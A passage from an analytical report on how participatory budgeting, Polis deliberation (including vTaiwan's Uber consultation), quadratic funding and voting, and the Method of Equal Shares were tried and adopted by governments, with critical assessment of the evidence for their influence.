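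The pilots gave councils practice and probably made the target easier to accept. But the government that set the target had chosen and funded the pilots, so it needed less persuading than an institution hearing about someone else's trial. The target was an agreement, not a law, and a council might meet part of it by giving residents a say over services it already planned to fund. This could affect important spending, but it could also just relabel a consultation.

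Counts of Scottish programmes are no guide to what happened. Dias put the number at 200 to 210 in 2018, and the atlas put it at 34 a year later. Scotland has 32 councils, so the atlas may have counted each council's whole programme once, while Dias may have counted each local vote separately.

Both cases support the idea that a trial can help a method grow inside the government that hosted the trial. But in both, people who controlled public money wanted the method from the start.

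### Software from Barcelona and Madrid

Online platforms have made participatory budgeting easier to copy. Madrid's city government launched one called Consul in 2015 and released it as free software that other governments can adapt. Barcelona's platform, Decidim, grew out of the city's protest and free software movements at about the same time. Barcelona City Council says Decidim has more than 3.5 million registered participants and that organisations in over 30 countries have used it. Cities that use it include Helsinki, Mexico City, Lyon and New York.

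Decidim is free software, so towns pay no licence fee, but a small town still needs someone to set it up. In Catalonia, public bodies that serve many municipalities provide this help, which has made Decidim the region's standard platform. A town there can adopt it without running its own trial or finding a technical team.

Peiruza-Parga, Balcells and colleagues (2026), in *Between Resilience and Abandonment*, followed all 90 Catalan municipalities that had used Decidim for participatory budgeting since 2015. Local governments that inherited a programme from the previous term continued it in 93 cases and abandoned it in 42, an abandonment rate of 31% per term.

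Abandonment was more likely after a change of ruling party, mainly when the new mayor came from the centre-left Socialists' Party of Catalonia. Programmes lasted longer in towns that had already run several rounds or had formal rules on participation, and in towns with high election turnout or many civic associations. Unlike in Brazil, a town's finances made no clear difference, as municipal debt did not predict abandonment.

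Experience and formal rules may partly reflect how enthusiastic a town already was. The last term in the data was unfinished, so the researchers counted a programme as abandoned if they found no plan for another round. Still, nearly a third of inherited programmes ended even though every town in the study had the software. Once a tool is cheap and available, whether it survives depends heavily on local politics.

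### Less power as it spread

The share of public money that residents control has usually been much smaller in later programmes than in Porto Alegre at its height:

| Place and year | Share of total budget |
|---|---|
| Porto Alegre, 1994 | 16% |
| Porto Alegre, 2016 | 0.6% |
| Porto Alegre, 2025 | 0.16% |
| Scotland, target for 2021 | 1% |
| New York, 2017 | less than 0.05% |

Small budgets can pay for things people value, such as a safe crossing near a school, but they do not let residents change a city's priorities. Officials can support a programme of this size without giving up control of anything important, which helps explain why so many have supported one.

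The aims of participatory budgeting also changed. Dias and colleagues argue that it lost much of its ambition as it became ordinary public policy. Its early supporters in South America wanted to move money to poor areas and fight corruption. European governments have mostly used it to rebuild trust in institutions, without changing how they make other decisions. In most German programmes, participants only advise officials.

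Programmes that change more may be less likely to last. Peiruza-Parga and colleagues cite research on Brazil by Wampler and Goldfrank, who found that programmes closely tied to a party's political project changed more but were easier for the next government to drop. More technical programmes with formal rules seemed less likely to be dropped but changed less. This is a problem for premise 4, which requires a tool both to influence decisions and to last.

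Another chapter in *Hope for Democracy* describes how officials in the Chilean region of Los Ríos bargained over that power. In 2014, the region's appointed head proposed letting residents' organisations decide how to spend half of a fund for small public works. The elected regional councillors, who used the fund to keep promises to local mayors and voters, thought this was too much. Community leaders came to the meeting to support the plan, and the councillors settled on 30%. Chilean law also made the community's choices advisory, so each municipal council kept the final say.

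## Polis-style deliberation: influence without a binding role

Polis shows officials what people think but leaves the decision to the officials, whereas participatory budgeting at its strongest let residents decide how a city spent its money. Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber made Polis a standard example of software that changes laws. Its history is therefore a good test of premise 4, that adoption gives a tool lasting weight in decisions.

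### From votes to a map of opinion

To start a Polis conversation, an organiser writes a question and usually about two dozen short opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. Participants can't reply to each other. Audrey Tang, an activist programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, argued in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that trolls lose much of their motivation when they can't reply.

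The votes fill a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Much of the table stays empty because most people leave after a few minutes. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines 119 conversations and finds that in those where new statements kept arriving, the median participant voted on only 15% of the statements available. The software has to estimate the group's overall opinion from these partial answers. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) calls this a fundamental challenge for such platforms.

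Polis then looks for patterns in the table. If nearly everyone who wants to ban Uber also disagrees that the market should decide, one vote predicts the other, and a single scale can represent both statements. The software finds the two scales that capture most of the differences between people and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. People who voted alike appear close together, and a clustering program divides them into two to five opinion groups.

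Finally, the software scores each statement. *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation that develops Polis, gives the formula. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agree votes and divides by the total number of votes plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added numbers keep a group's result close to one half when few of its members have voted.

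Suppose a conversation has one group of 300 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 285 of 300 | 20 of 100 | 76% | 286/302 × 21/102 ≈ 0.195 |
| Y | 210 of 300 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 211/302 × 71/102 ≈ 0.49 |

Polis ranks statements by support from people who usually disagree, instead of by total support, which is called bridging. A statement that most people in both groups accept can therefore rank above the one that would win an ordinary vote. Community Notes ranks corrections on a similar principle.

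Bridging protects minorities because one small group that firmly opposes a statement can keep the statement's score low. But the result depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had treated all 400 people as a single group, X would have come first, with a score of 0.76 to Y's 0.70.

### How reliable is the map?

Gelauff tried to reproduce the opinion groups Polis had reported and could not. The software redraws its map as votes come in, starting each time from the previous version, so the final groups depend partly on how the conversation unfolded. When he recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. He does not claim his numbers are better, but an official should hesitate before concluding from a Polis map that the public falls into exactly three camps. The software also never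 looks for fewer than two groups, so it will usually divide even participants who mostly agree.

Polis conversations tend to show a lot of agreement. In Gelauff's data, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Organisers often take this as a sign that people have more in common than politics suggests.

Part of the explanation may be that Polis picks the next statement to show by a weighted lottery. A statement with ten agree votes and no others gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagree votes, so people see popular statements far more often. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance. Comparing conversations from that period with others could show how much the weighting matters.

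Other algorithms might summarise opinion better than Polis does. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the one from Polis. Still, a Polis map can show an official which proposals are acceptable to people on both sides of a dispute, which a petition can't do.

### A minister asks for a platform

In 2014, students and activists in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") had played a leading part in the protest, and President Ma Ying-jeou's government wanted a better way to communicate with young people.

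That December, Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without a department, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for help. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, she wanted a platform for "rational discussion and deliberation of policy issues" that the whole nation could use.

The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combined Polis and other online tools with public meetings. Each issue went through four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. One early case concerned a new type of company. Tsai had asked how to keep Taiwanese start-ups from registering in the Cayman Islands. According to a presentation on Speaker Deck, discussion opened on 1 February 2015, and a draft act went to the legislature three months later, on 1 May.

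vTaiwan therefore had a sponsor before it had a track record. A protest had given the government a reason to listen (see "Other routes into government"), and the minister could bring the relevant ministries to the table.

Polis's developers made the software open source in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023). Other governments could then run it on their own servers and adapt it.

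### The Uber consultation and the fines

Uber came to Taiwan in 2013 and was soon in conflict with taxi drivers. vTaiwan took up the dispute in August 2015 at the request of several government departments. More than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan*. Two groups formed, and the one against Uber was about twice as large as the one in favour.

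As the voting went on, people on each side began writing statements that the other side might accept, on subjects such as passenger safety and insurance. By the end, seven statements had almost universal approval. One was "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime". Others were proposals to register private passenger vehicles and to let drivers join several fleets and platforms.

The organisers then held a two-hour public meeting with the companies, drivers and officials involved. According to g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, Uber agreed to the consensus, and the administration pledged to turn all of it into regulation.

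A different government took office in May 2016. That December, the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000), as Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reported. This was the highest such fine in the world. The cabinet said policymakers had reached a consensus on the increase. Uber called it "a rushed decision, taken without consultation".

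Uber later gave up its own model and, after several months of talks with the transport ministry, agreed to work with licensed taxi fleets under a government scheme called Multi Purpose Taxi. Uber described this as the second time it had changed its operating model under the government's guidance. Its drivers needed taxi licences and plates, and the ministry planned to allow in-app meters and fares fixed in advance.

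The outcome partly fits the consensus. People had asked for registered vehicles and equal treatment of Uber and taxis, and Uber became part of the taxi system. One could also see the fines as a way to enforce registration. But the consensus statements that MIT Technology Review quotes include nothing like the 167-fold increase in the maximum fine, which is a major policy choice.

Statements general enough to please nearly everyone can fit many different laws. "A fair regulatory regime" might mean light rules for everyone or taxi rules for Uber. To judge how much the consultation contributed, we would need to know what the transport ministry was planning before August 2015. Vrydagh had that kind of evidence for the Brussels transport plan.

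### What the 80% figure counts

The best-known claim about vTaiwan is that 80% of its cases led to "some decisive government action". The figure comes from the project itself, on g0v's information page, and covers the 26 cases vTaiwan had discussed by the end of February 2018.

That would be about 21 cases, but g0v gave only three examples and did not define decisive action. The first two were the Uber regulation and a law letting financial companies test new products under relaxed rules. The third concerned intimate images shared without consent, for which g0v described an online survey but no government action.

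The figure seems to have included bills that were still drafts. According to a transcript on archive.tw (2020), Tang told the participation researcher Beth Noveck and a colleague in January 2020 that the total had barely changed, although a few cases had since "moved from draft to actually passed by the parliament".

A draft bill can easily fail to become law. In 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a long dispute about selling alcohol online. They proposed payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores, so that shop staff could check the buyer's age. The Ma government put these ideas into a bill within weeks. Then the new administration withdrew all the bills waiting for approval and never reintroduced this one. Whether this case belongs among the 80% depends on whether sending a bill to parliament counts as decisive.

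The Tyee (2020) gives a more useful count of around a dozen laws and regulations in force, with more waiting to pass. If each came from a different case, that would be about 46% of the 26 cases. This is still a high rate for a consultation with no legal force, but it doesn't show how many of the laws would have passed anyway.

The choice of cases probably raised the rate too. The government could refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, and the Tsai Ing-wen administration used it only for digital economy questions. Tang told Noveck that the process works best when ministers and legislators know little about a topic. People hold fewer entrenched positions on such topics, and a ministry that agrees to consult on one may already intend to regulate it. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, wanted the government to try vTaiwan on pension and labour reform. Without such tests, vTaiwan's record can't show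 that Polis would settle a dispute in which large groups stand to lose money.

The claims also grew as people repeated them. Noveck's colleague called the 26 cases "26 pieces of legislation" in a question to Tang. Some accounts give the number of participants as 200,000, but Democracy Technologies describes that figure as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Tang co-wrote one of the main academic accounts, *vTaiwan*, with Hsiao, Lin and colleagues. Under this report's definition, vTaiwan's reputation was stronger than its track record.

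### From government partner to volunteer group

vTaiwan depended on a minister throughout its most influential years. When the government changed in May 2016, it had no sponsor for five months, until Tang joined the cabinet. Tang credits opposition legislators with keeping it alive by pressing the new premier to continue it. Between 2015 and 2018, the government's use of vTaiwan was at level 2 on the adoption scale, because ministries used it repeatedly but could stop whenever they wanted.

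Its supporters tried to change that with a digital communications bill, which would have required the government to support open discussion of digital issues and the cabinet to respond to the results. Jason Hsu, an activist who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called the system "a tiger without teeth" while the bill was pending in 2018.

The bill failed. Tang said the reason was technical, because the president had since promised a separate digital ministry, which made the bill's wording about the cabinet out of date. Tang expected the law creating the ministry to make responses binding instead. Taiwan now has a digital ministry, but vTaiwan no longer has direct government support.

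Hsu later told the Daily Beast that vTaiwan "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018" and that legislators didn't take it seriously because nothing obliged the government to adopt its recommendations. Noveck's reply, *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, largely accepted the article's facts. She had long suspected that the early success had not led to lasting influence, but she argued that this was common. Residents of Madrid submitted 28,000 proposals on the city's participation site from 2015, and only one became policy.

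Hsu's statement is a little too strong if it means that nothing happened after 2018. By early 2020, the groups concerned with electric scooters had reached an agreement through a vTaiwan discussion, though no regulation had followed. Tang also argued that the project should be judged by what grew out of it. Ministries now had participation officers, civil servants trained to run similar consultations, and their network had handled 60 cases. On this view, vTaiwan was a place to test ways of consulting the public, and the government adopted the parts that worked.

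The best evidence in Taiwan for the track-record-first argument is Tang's statement that vTaiwan was the first example to show career civil servants that public input could lower their risk and save them time. But Tang was the minister responsible for much of this work and had good reason to describe it as a success. Tang also backed both the experiment and its successors, so we can't tell whether the results would have persuaded a minister with no connection to g0v.

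The successors may also explain why accounts of vTaiwan conflict. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes it as a government-run process in which staff from the relevant agencies must take part, but Tang told Noveck that volunteers ran it and that it was closer to the civic technology community than to any minister. The project's description fits the participation officers better than it fits vTaiwan.

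Five to seven active volunteers now keep vTaiwan running, and about 50 people attend a typical event, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. The 2025 paper *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes a December 2024 discussion of AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and 44 attended a workshop. Polis divided the voters into five groups averaging about 21 people, so a few more votes could have changed a statement's score considerably.

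The volunteers still have some access to government. They presented their findings on AI to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission in March 2025, and say the Commission's recommendations on a draft law reflect some of those findings. They acknowledge that they have no hard data on how many policies they have shaped. A report from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs recommends small, close partnerships with g0v, because a loose network of volunteers is difficult for a public body to work with.

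### Join, the official alternative

When the vTaiwan volunteers wanted changes to a fraud law, they filed a petition on Join, the government's own participation site. Join started a few months after vTaiwan, and Tang reshaped it using ideas from g0v. Join's petitions are at level 4 because any petition with 5,000 signatures goes to the relevant agencies, which must give a reasoned response.

Join reaches far more people than vTaiwan, with more than 10 million visitors by January 2020 in a country of 23 million. Its users are older and less technical, and its subjects range from hospitals to fishing. By June 2022, people had submitted 13,853 proposals, and 289 (2%) had reached the threshold. Bertelsmann Stiftung found that the official responses tended to be thorough.

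In one case, a group of businesswomen collected 6,100 signatures in two weeks for a proposal to end restrictions on the sale of menstrual cups, and the authorities approved it in March 2017. Another petition called for caning drunk drivers and people who commit sexual assault or child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted in a Polis discussion of the idea. The proposals that won broad support included locks that stop a drunk person from starting a car, and none involved caning.

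Polis can still improve a discussion on Join, but Taiwan gave legal weight to the petition, a much older tool. The duty to respond depends on the number of signatures, which measures total support rather than bridging, or agreement across opposing groups. A proposal that 5,000 people sign would qualify even if everyone else opposed it, while a compromise that both sides accept has no special standing.

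Join doesn't bind the government either, since agencies can reject a petition as long as they explain why. Even so, Wu Min Hsuan, an activist from the Sunflower Movement, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that Join had been much more productive than vTaiwan. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, thought it helped that the government ran Join.

vTaiwan's weakness may have been the price of acceptance. Tang thought the political parties supported it because it did not threaten their power, and expected tools designed to displace elected representatives to struggle whenever a new administration arrived. Yet Tang also said that "without binding power there really is nothing left" to such tools. Participatory budgeting in Brazil faced a similar trade-off.

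### Polis in other countries

The Uber case became well known abroad. Organisers in Austria, Finland and the Philippines all cited Taiwan as an inspiration, so Polis was still spreading to other countries because of vTaiwan's reputation after Taiwan's government had largely stopped using vTaiwan.

Most organisations that try Polis seem to use it only once or twice. Gelauff identified the organisers of 256 conversations. There were 139 of them, an average of fewer than two conversations each, though one Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 31. These numbers include charities and companies as well as governments, and exclude conversations whose data never became public.

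| Place | Who asked for it | What officials promised | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 2022 | Organisers of a climate assembly commissioned by the climate ministry | A response to the assembly, not to the Polis results | No |
| Uruguay, 2020–21 | A university team | No known commitment | No known repeat |
| Britain, 2020 | Demos, a think tank | No known commitment | Education ministry has had its own version since 2025 |
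| Finland, from 2023 | Sitra, a public innovation fund | No known duty to respond | Yes, on a national platform |
| New Zealand, 2016–19 | A newspaper and two facilitators | No known commitment | Six conversations, then use by a government agency |
| Philippines, from 2020 | A business association working with mayors | No known duty to respond | Five consultations in six cities |

Neither the Uruguayan case nor the 2020 British one was a government consultation, though both often appear in lists of national uses. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Featured Case Studies*, a team of 13 from Uruguay's national university and elsewhere set up Polis to find common ground on a sprawling law put to a referendum, and attracted 16,499 people. In the British case, Demos asked a representative sample of 997 people about the use of personal data in political campaigns. Britain's Department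 for Education now has its own version of the software, but that alone doesn't count as adoption.

#### Austria's climate assembly

The most detailed evidence of what happens to Polis results inside an official process comes from Austria. A petition with almost 400,000 signatures led parliament to ask for a citizens' assembly on climate change, and the climate ministry paid for it, according to ÖGUT's *Assembly for Climate Action*. The 84 members met over six weekends in 2022. Before the last two weekends, they put draft ideas to the public in five Polis conversations.

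*Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*, by Paice and Rausch, reports that Austria's largest tabloid put the conversations on its front page and that between 5,000 and 6,000 people cast 833,000 votes. Participants also added so many statements that the assembly members' own ideas were hard to find. Some members complained that their friends had to vote on hundreds of statements before reaching theirs. Paice and Rausch had introduced Polis to the assembly, which makes their criticism more credible.

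The members had less than four hours to consider both the Polis results and comments from scientists on their draft recommendations. Many prioritized the scientists' comments and barely looked at the Polis results. According to the official evaluation, the members interviewed liked the idea of involving the public but judged how it worked "exclusively critically". Facilitators were more positive. They said the votes reassured some groups that the public would accept their proposals, and one group turned a cluster of public suggestions into a recommendation.

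The assembly sent 93 recommendations to the government, and the climate minister promised to respond to all of them. The University of Graz reports that the government took up some, such as extending a subsidy for repairs. But the online votes on Polis were only advice to the assembly, and the assembly could only advise the government. Even if the government had adopted every recommendation, the votes might have had very little influence on those decisions.

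#### Finland, the Philippines and New Zealand

Finland has gone further towards permanent use. Its 2023 campaign, "What do you think, Finland?", drew on the Uber case. Since then, Sitra and the public company DigiFinland have had Voxit, a national platform based on Polis. Voxit moved to its own code in 2026. A dedicated platform suggests level 3 if it has a stable budget and staff. It is too early to know whether Finnish officials will change decisions because of Voxit.

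In the Philippines, the Makati Business Club won over mayors partly through its standing as an association of business leaders. It has also trained government staff to run Polis, which could let the consultations continue without the club.

New Zealand comes closest to the path the track-record-first argument describes. Two facilitators and a national newspaper ran six public conversations on subjects such as tax, sugar and a universal basic income. A staff member at a government agency noticed them without having asked for them, and the agency then used the method to help develop national policy. This account comes from Polis's developer, which doesn't explain how much the results affected the policy.

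## Quadratic funding and voting: from crypto grants to public money

Supporters of quadratic funding have followed the track-record-first strategy very closely. Since 2019 they have used the method outside government to give more than $60 million to open-source software and other projects of public benefit, according to *The mechanisms, and where they've been tried*, a list kept by RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes the method. Premise 1 is that trials like these can show whether a tool would work in government. But crypto donors differ from taxpayers, and a related voting rule that reached several public bodies met a legal obstacle that no private trial would have exposed.

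### The square of the sum of the square roots

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) sets out the quadratic funding rule. The rule takes the square root of each gift to a project, adds up the roots and squares the total. The project receives that amount, and a matching fund pays whatever the gifts don't cover.

If a hundred people give $1 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000 (100²), of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives $100 (10²) and the fund adds nothing.

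The rule is meant to correct for free riding. With ordinary donations, someone who gives an extra dollar to a park appeal raises the park's funding by only a dollar, and other people get most of the benefit. Under the quadratic rule, if one of the hundred donors raises her gift from $1 to $1.10, the project's total rises by almost $10. Buterin and colleagues proved that the rule gives every project the amount that produces the greatest total benefit, if everyone acts selfishly and independently and the fund can pay the full amount the formula sets.

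They also assumed that society had already distributed wealth fairly, a large assumption for anyone spending public money. Suppose 100 residents of a poor district give $1 each to their playground, and 100 residents of a rich district give $25 each to theirs. The poor district's playground receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000, and the rich district's receives (100 × √25)² = $250,000, or 25 times as much.

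Real funds are limited, so Gitcoin, which has run most of the rounds, calculates what the formula would add to each project and scales all the amounts down proportionally to fit a fixed pot. Suppose two projects have each raised $100, one from a hundred gifts of $1 and the other from ten gifts of $10. The formula would add $9,900 to the first and $900 to the second. If the pot is $1,080, they get $990 and $90.

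### One person with a hundred accounts

The same arithmetic rewards fraud, because someone who opens a hundred accounts and gives $1 from each to her own project turns $100 into $10,000. Even if the fund paid only a tenth of what the formula prescribes, a person posing as 20 donors would double her money. When the pot is fixed, her profit comes from the other projects' share. Buterin and colleagues wrote that without reasonable control of fraud the method "simply cannot get off the ground".

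Collusion among real people is harder to stop. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and agree to split the proceeds, and the fund again pays a tenth of the formula's amount. The project receives $1 million, so each member gets $10,000, a profit of $9,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801, which is $801 more than she would have made by keeping the agreement. Buterin and colleagues expected many cartels to collapse for this reason, unless the members could watch and punish one another. The temptation to cheat doesn't break up a group of friends who back each other's projects out of loyalty.

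### The related rule for votes

Quadratic voting came first, in a 2012 proposal by Weyl. Each voter gets the same number of credits, and the credits used on an option equal the square of the votes cast for it, so one vote takes one credit, two take four, and three take nine. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single bill or five votes on each of four bills. People can show how much they care about something, but have to give up influence elsewhere.

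In quadratic voting, everyone starts with the same number of credits, so rich voters have no advantage. Fake voters are still a danger in an open online poll, but not in a legislature, where the members are known. Quadratic voting is therefore much easier for a public body to try than quadratic funding.

### Gitcoin's rounds, 2019 to 2026

Companies and foundations supply Gitcoin's matching money, and the public donates to vetted projects over a fixed period. *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI system compiled from the organisation's forum posts, covers the programme from its first round of a few thousand dollars in 2019 to the 24th numbered round, which began in October 2025. The largest round, in December 2021, raised $6.1 million. One project had taken about 65% of a category in the previous round, so Gitcoin capped each project's share of the matching money at 2.5%.

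In June 2022, Gitcoin's analysts classified 16,000 of the 44,000 contributors as fake and estimated that $879,000, about a quarter of the money, would have been misallocated if they had not intervened. Their detection methods were not public, so outsiders could not check the estimate or find out how many honest donors the analysts had excluded by mistake.

Another complaint, besides fraud, was that the formula favoured the most popular projects too heavily. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds, and six said this. Donors had no time to read every description, so they gave to names they knew, and a project could often gain more from marketing than from better work. The paper traces the bias towards popular projects to the original proof, which assumes that people act alone. When people give partly to please friends,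 the formula pays large, friendly groups too much.

Since late 2023, most rounds have used a replacement that Miller and colleagues designed. It groups donors by the projects they gave to, so a donor can belong to several groups. To calculate a project's match, the formula takes each pair of groups, leaves out anyone who belongs to both, and adds up what the remaining members of each group gave to the project. Leaving aside some weighting, it then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. If one group gave $100 and the other nothing, the result is zero, but if each gave $50, the result is $50. The project's match depends on the total across all pairs. This is a form of bridging, and a hundred fake accounts that support only one project add little or nothing to its match.

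By the time of the paper, 32 of 38 rounds had used the new formula or a blend of the two, and they had given out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight managers thought the new formula distributed money better, but Weyl helped to invent both formulas. Four of the managers also worried that the new one gave people less reason to take part, because a small gift no longer attracted a large match.

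The defences also disadvantage honest donors. Giveth, the platform that ran the quadratic part of the 2025 round, said donors had to pass an identity check, either with a high enough score or with enough separate proofs that they were real people. One project that had raised a relatively large sum asked why its match was so small. An organiser explained in *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had qualified for matching. Four of those came from people who had supported nothing else, so the formula discounted them. A city that used this formula would also discount donations from parents who gave only to their own school's playground.

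Gitcoin now relies less on quadratic funding. It closed its grants business unit in mid-2025, and it says the round that autumn allocated over $1.8 million through a mix of quadratic funding and several other methods. In the quadratic part, 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 projects, as Luz reports in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, and the fund added $300,000, or about eight dollars for every dollar donated.

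An official who studied this record would learn a lot about donors, dollars and fraud, but much less about whether the money did more good than a grants committee could have done with it. The evidence that the new formula raises welfare comes from simulations with 25 hypothetical donors, and the interviews covered managers' opinions of the results.

### Colorado's secret ballots

Legislators in Colorado started using quadratic voting in the spring of 2019, at almost the same time as Gitcoin's first round, so Gitcoin's record can't have persuaded them. Their problem was that Democrats in the state's House of Representatives had more spending bills than money to fund them. In 2018, each member had received 15 votes to give to 15 bills. According to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, this method produced what Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations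 Committee, called a "big blob" of bills with about the same support. The quadratic vote in 2019 produced a clear ranking.

The results were advisory, and leaders sometimes overrode them to protect a bill they considered critical. Still, the House Democrats used the method again in 2021, 2022 and 2023. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* records that Senate Democrats joined in 2021, when the two caucuses had $50 million to spend and more than 80 bills to consider, and that Senate Republicans ran their own vote in 2022. Hansen hoped to make quadratic voting "a regular part of how we do business".

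State agencies also used it. In 2020, a task force of ten public and private agencies ranked 19 behavioural health proposals and found strong support for creating a new state agency, a proposal the governor then endorsed. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the groups' choices. All of this was level 2 on the adoption scale (repeated use at officials' discretion). Hansen was the main sponsor in the legislature.

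In July 2023, the conservative non-profit Public Trust Institute and David Fornof sued. According to the Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), each legislator received private links to the RadicalxChange Foundation's website and ranked the bills alone. The foundation then added up the votes, sent the totals back and destroyed the individual ballots.

The legislators argued that this was neither a meeting nor a formal decision, since every bill still had to go through public hearings and votes. Judge David Goldberg disagreed, because Colorado's open meetings law covers the process of making policy as well as the final vote. He ruled that legislators could not avoid the law by voting separately through a contractor. He also found that they had taken a position by secret ballot when they ranked the bills, and the law has forbidden secret ballots since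 2012. He banned the practice unless it became fully transparent.

The judge also called quadratic voting useful and lawful when it complies with the open meetings law, so the caucuses could have published their ballots and continued using it. But they had told the court that anonymity was critical to the exercise. A legislator may not want a colleague to see that she gave his bill nothing, and RadicalxChange lists privacy as a protection against vote buying. Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on* reports that House Democrats ranked their bills by a new process that April. Senate Democrats would probably have stopped anyway. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law* notes that the Senate president had said so in July 2023, the month of the lawsuit.

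Nobody anticipated this problem, despite four years of useful results. Even decades of trials in a company or crypto community would not have revealed it, because those groups can use a secret ballot where a legislature is not allowed to. Premise 1 can therefore fail because of a rule unrelated to how well the tool ranks bills.

### Other public uses

RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting* (the foundation's newer name for the method) lists several more governments. The table also includes Boulder, Colorado, where Gitcoin tried quadratic funding for local businesses.

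| Use | What the result did | Repeated? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado caucuses, 2019–23 | Advised party leaders on spending bills | Yes, until the ruling | 2 |
| Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, since 2019 | Helps the public choose favourite projects | Yes | 2, or 3 if the event's own staff and budget count |
| Gramado and João Pessoa, Brazil, 2019 | Ranked councillors' spending priorities | No known repeat | 1 |
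| Nashville, 2022 | Informed the budget chair's recommendations | No known repeat | 1 |
| New York council district 9, 2023 | Ranked residents' spending proposals | No known repeat | 1 |
| Boulder business relief, 2021 | Raised money for five businesses | No known repeat | None |

Nashville tried quadratic voting for much the same reason as Colorado. Its 40 council members had many requests and a tight budget. The committee chair, Burkley Allen, said in RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in Nashville* that the vote put the requests in a meaningful order, "not a bunch of things that got two votes each". This comment is evidence of satisfaction with the vote, but it doesn't show that the money was better spent.

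The New York vote, in Harlem, was open to residents, so the organisers had to verify identities. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* explains that they checked each registrant against the voter roll and then posted a code to that person's address. They sent no voting link to the 20% of registrants they could not find on the roll, although some may have been eligible people who had mistyped their details. About 18% of those who voted left credits unspent, perhaps because they had not understood the system. The leading proposal, $1 million for affordable housing, received 136 votes, probably from fewer than 136 people, since one person could cast several. A government can check identities more firmly than Gitcoin can, but doing so reduces turnout somewhat.

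Gitcoin, which is based in Boulder, ran the quadratic funding round there, according to RadicalxChange's *Direct Democracy in the Quadratic Rockies*, so Boulder is not a case of government adoption at any level. In June 2020, RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Funding* had announced Gitcoin's plan to take the method "mainstream" by helping town centres recover from the pandemic. Gitcoin and a group called city3 ran a similar experiment in Oakland, California, which raised about $4,000 from some 240 people for seven non-profits. RadicalxChange's September 2026 list still names only Gitcoin as a user of quadratic funding.

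### The Method of Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares, another rule from academic research, has reached city budgets with a much shorter track record. It is a way of counting votes in participatory budgeting that replaces the usual rule of funding the most popular projects first. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes the method as dividing the budget equally among the voters, on paper, and letting the supporters of a project buy it together out of their shares. The computer first picks the project whose cost its supporters can split most evenly in relation to what they gain, then deducts their payments and repeats.

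Suppose 1,000 people vote on €100,000, so each has a share of €100. The 600 voters in the north all want a cycle path and a car park, at €50,000 each. The 400 in the south want a €40,000 garden. Under the usual rule, the north's two projects win and use up the budget. Under Equal Shares, the northerners pay about €83 each for one of their projects, chosen by the city's tie-break rule, and have only €10,000 left between them, too little for the other. The southerners pay €100 each for their garden.

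This leaves €10,000 unspent. The Polish town of Wieliczka used the method in its 2023 "Green Million" vote, and *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes the town's procedure for such cases. The computer raised every voter's share by one unit of money and repeated the count until the winning projects used up the budget or the next increase would have overspent it.

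Aarau, in Switzerland, used Equal Shares the same year to allocate 50,000 Swiss francs. About 1,800 of its 22,000 residents voted on 33 projects. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), 17 won, and every district got something. The usual rule would have funded seven, which were more expensive on average. The researchers had tested ballot designs and explanations in a laboratory experiment, and the city based its own partly on the preliminary results, so a small trial directly shaped how a government used the tool. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) lists Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland as other users.

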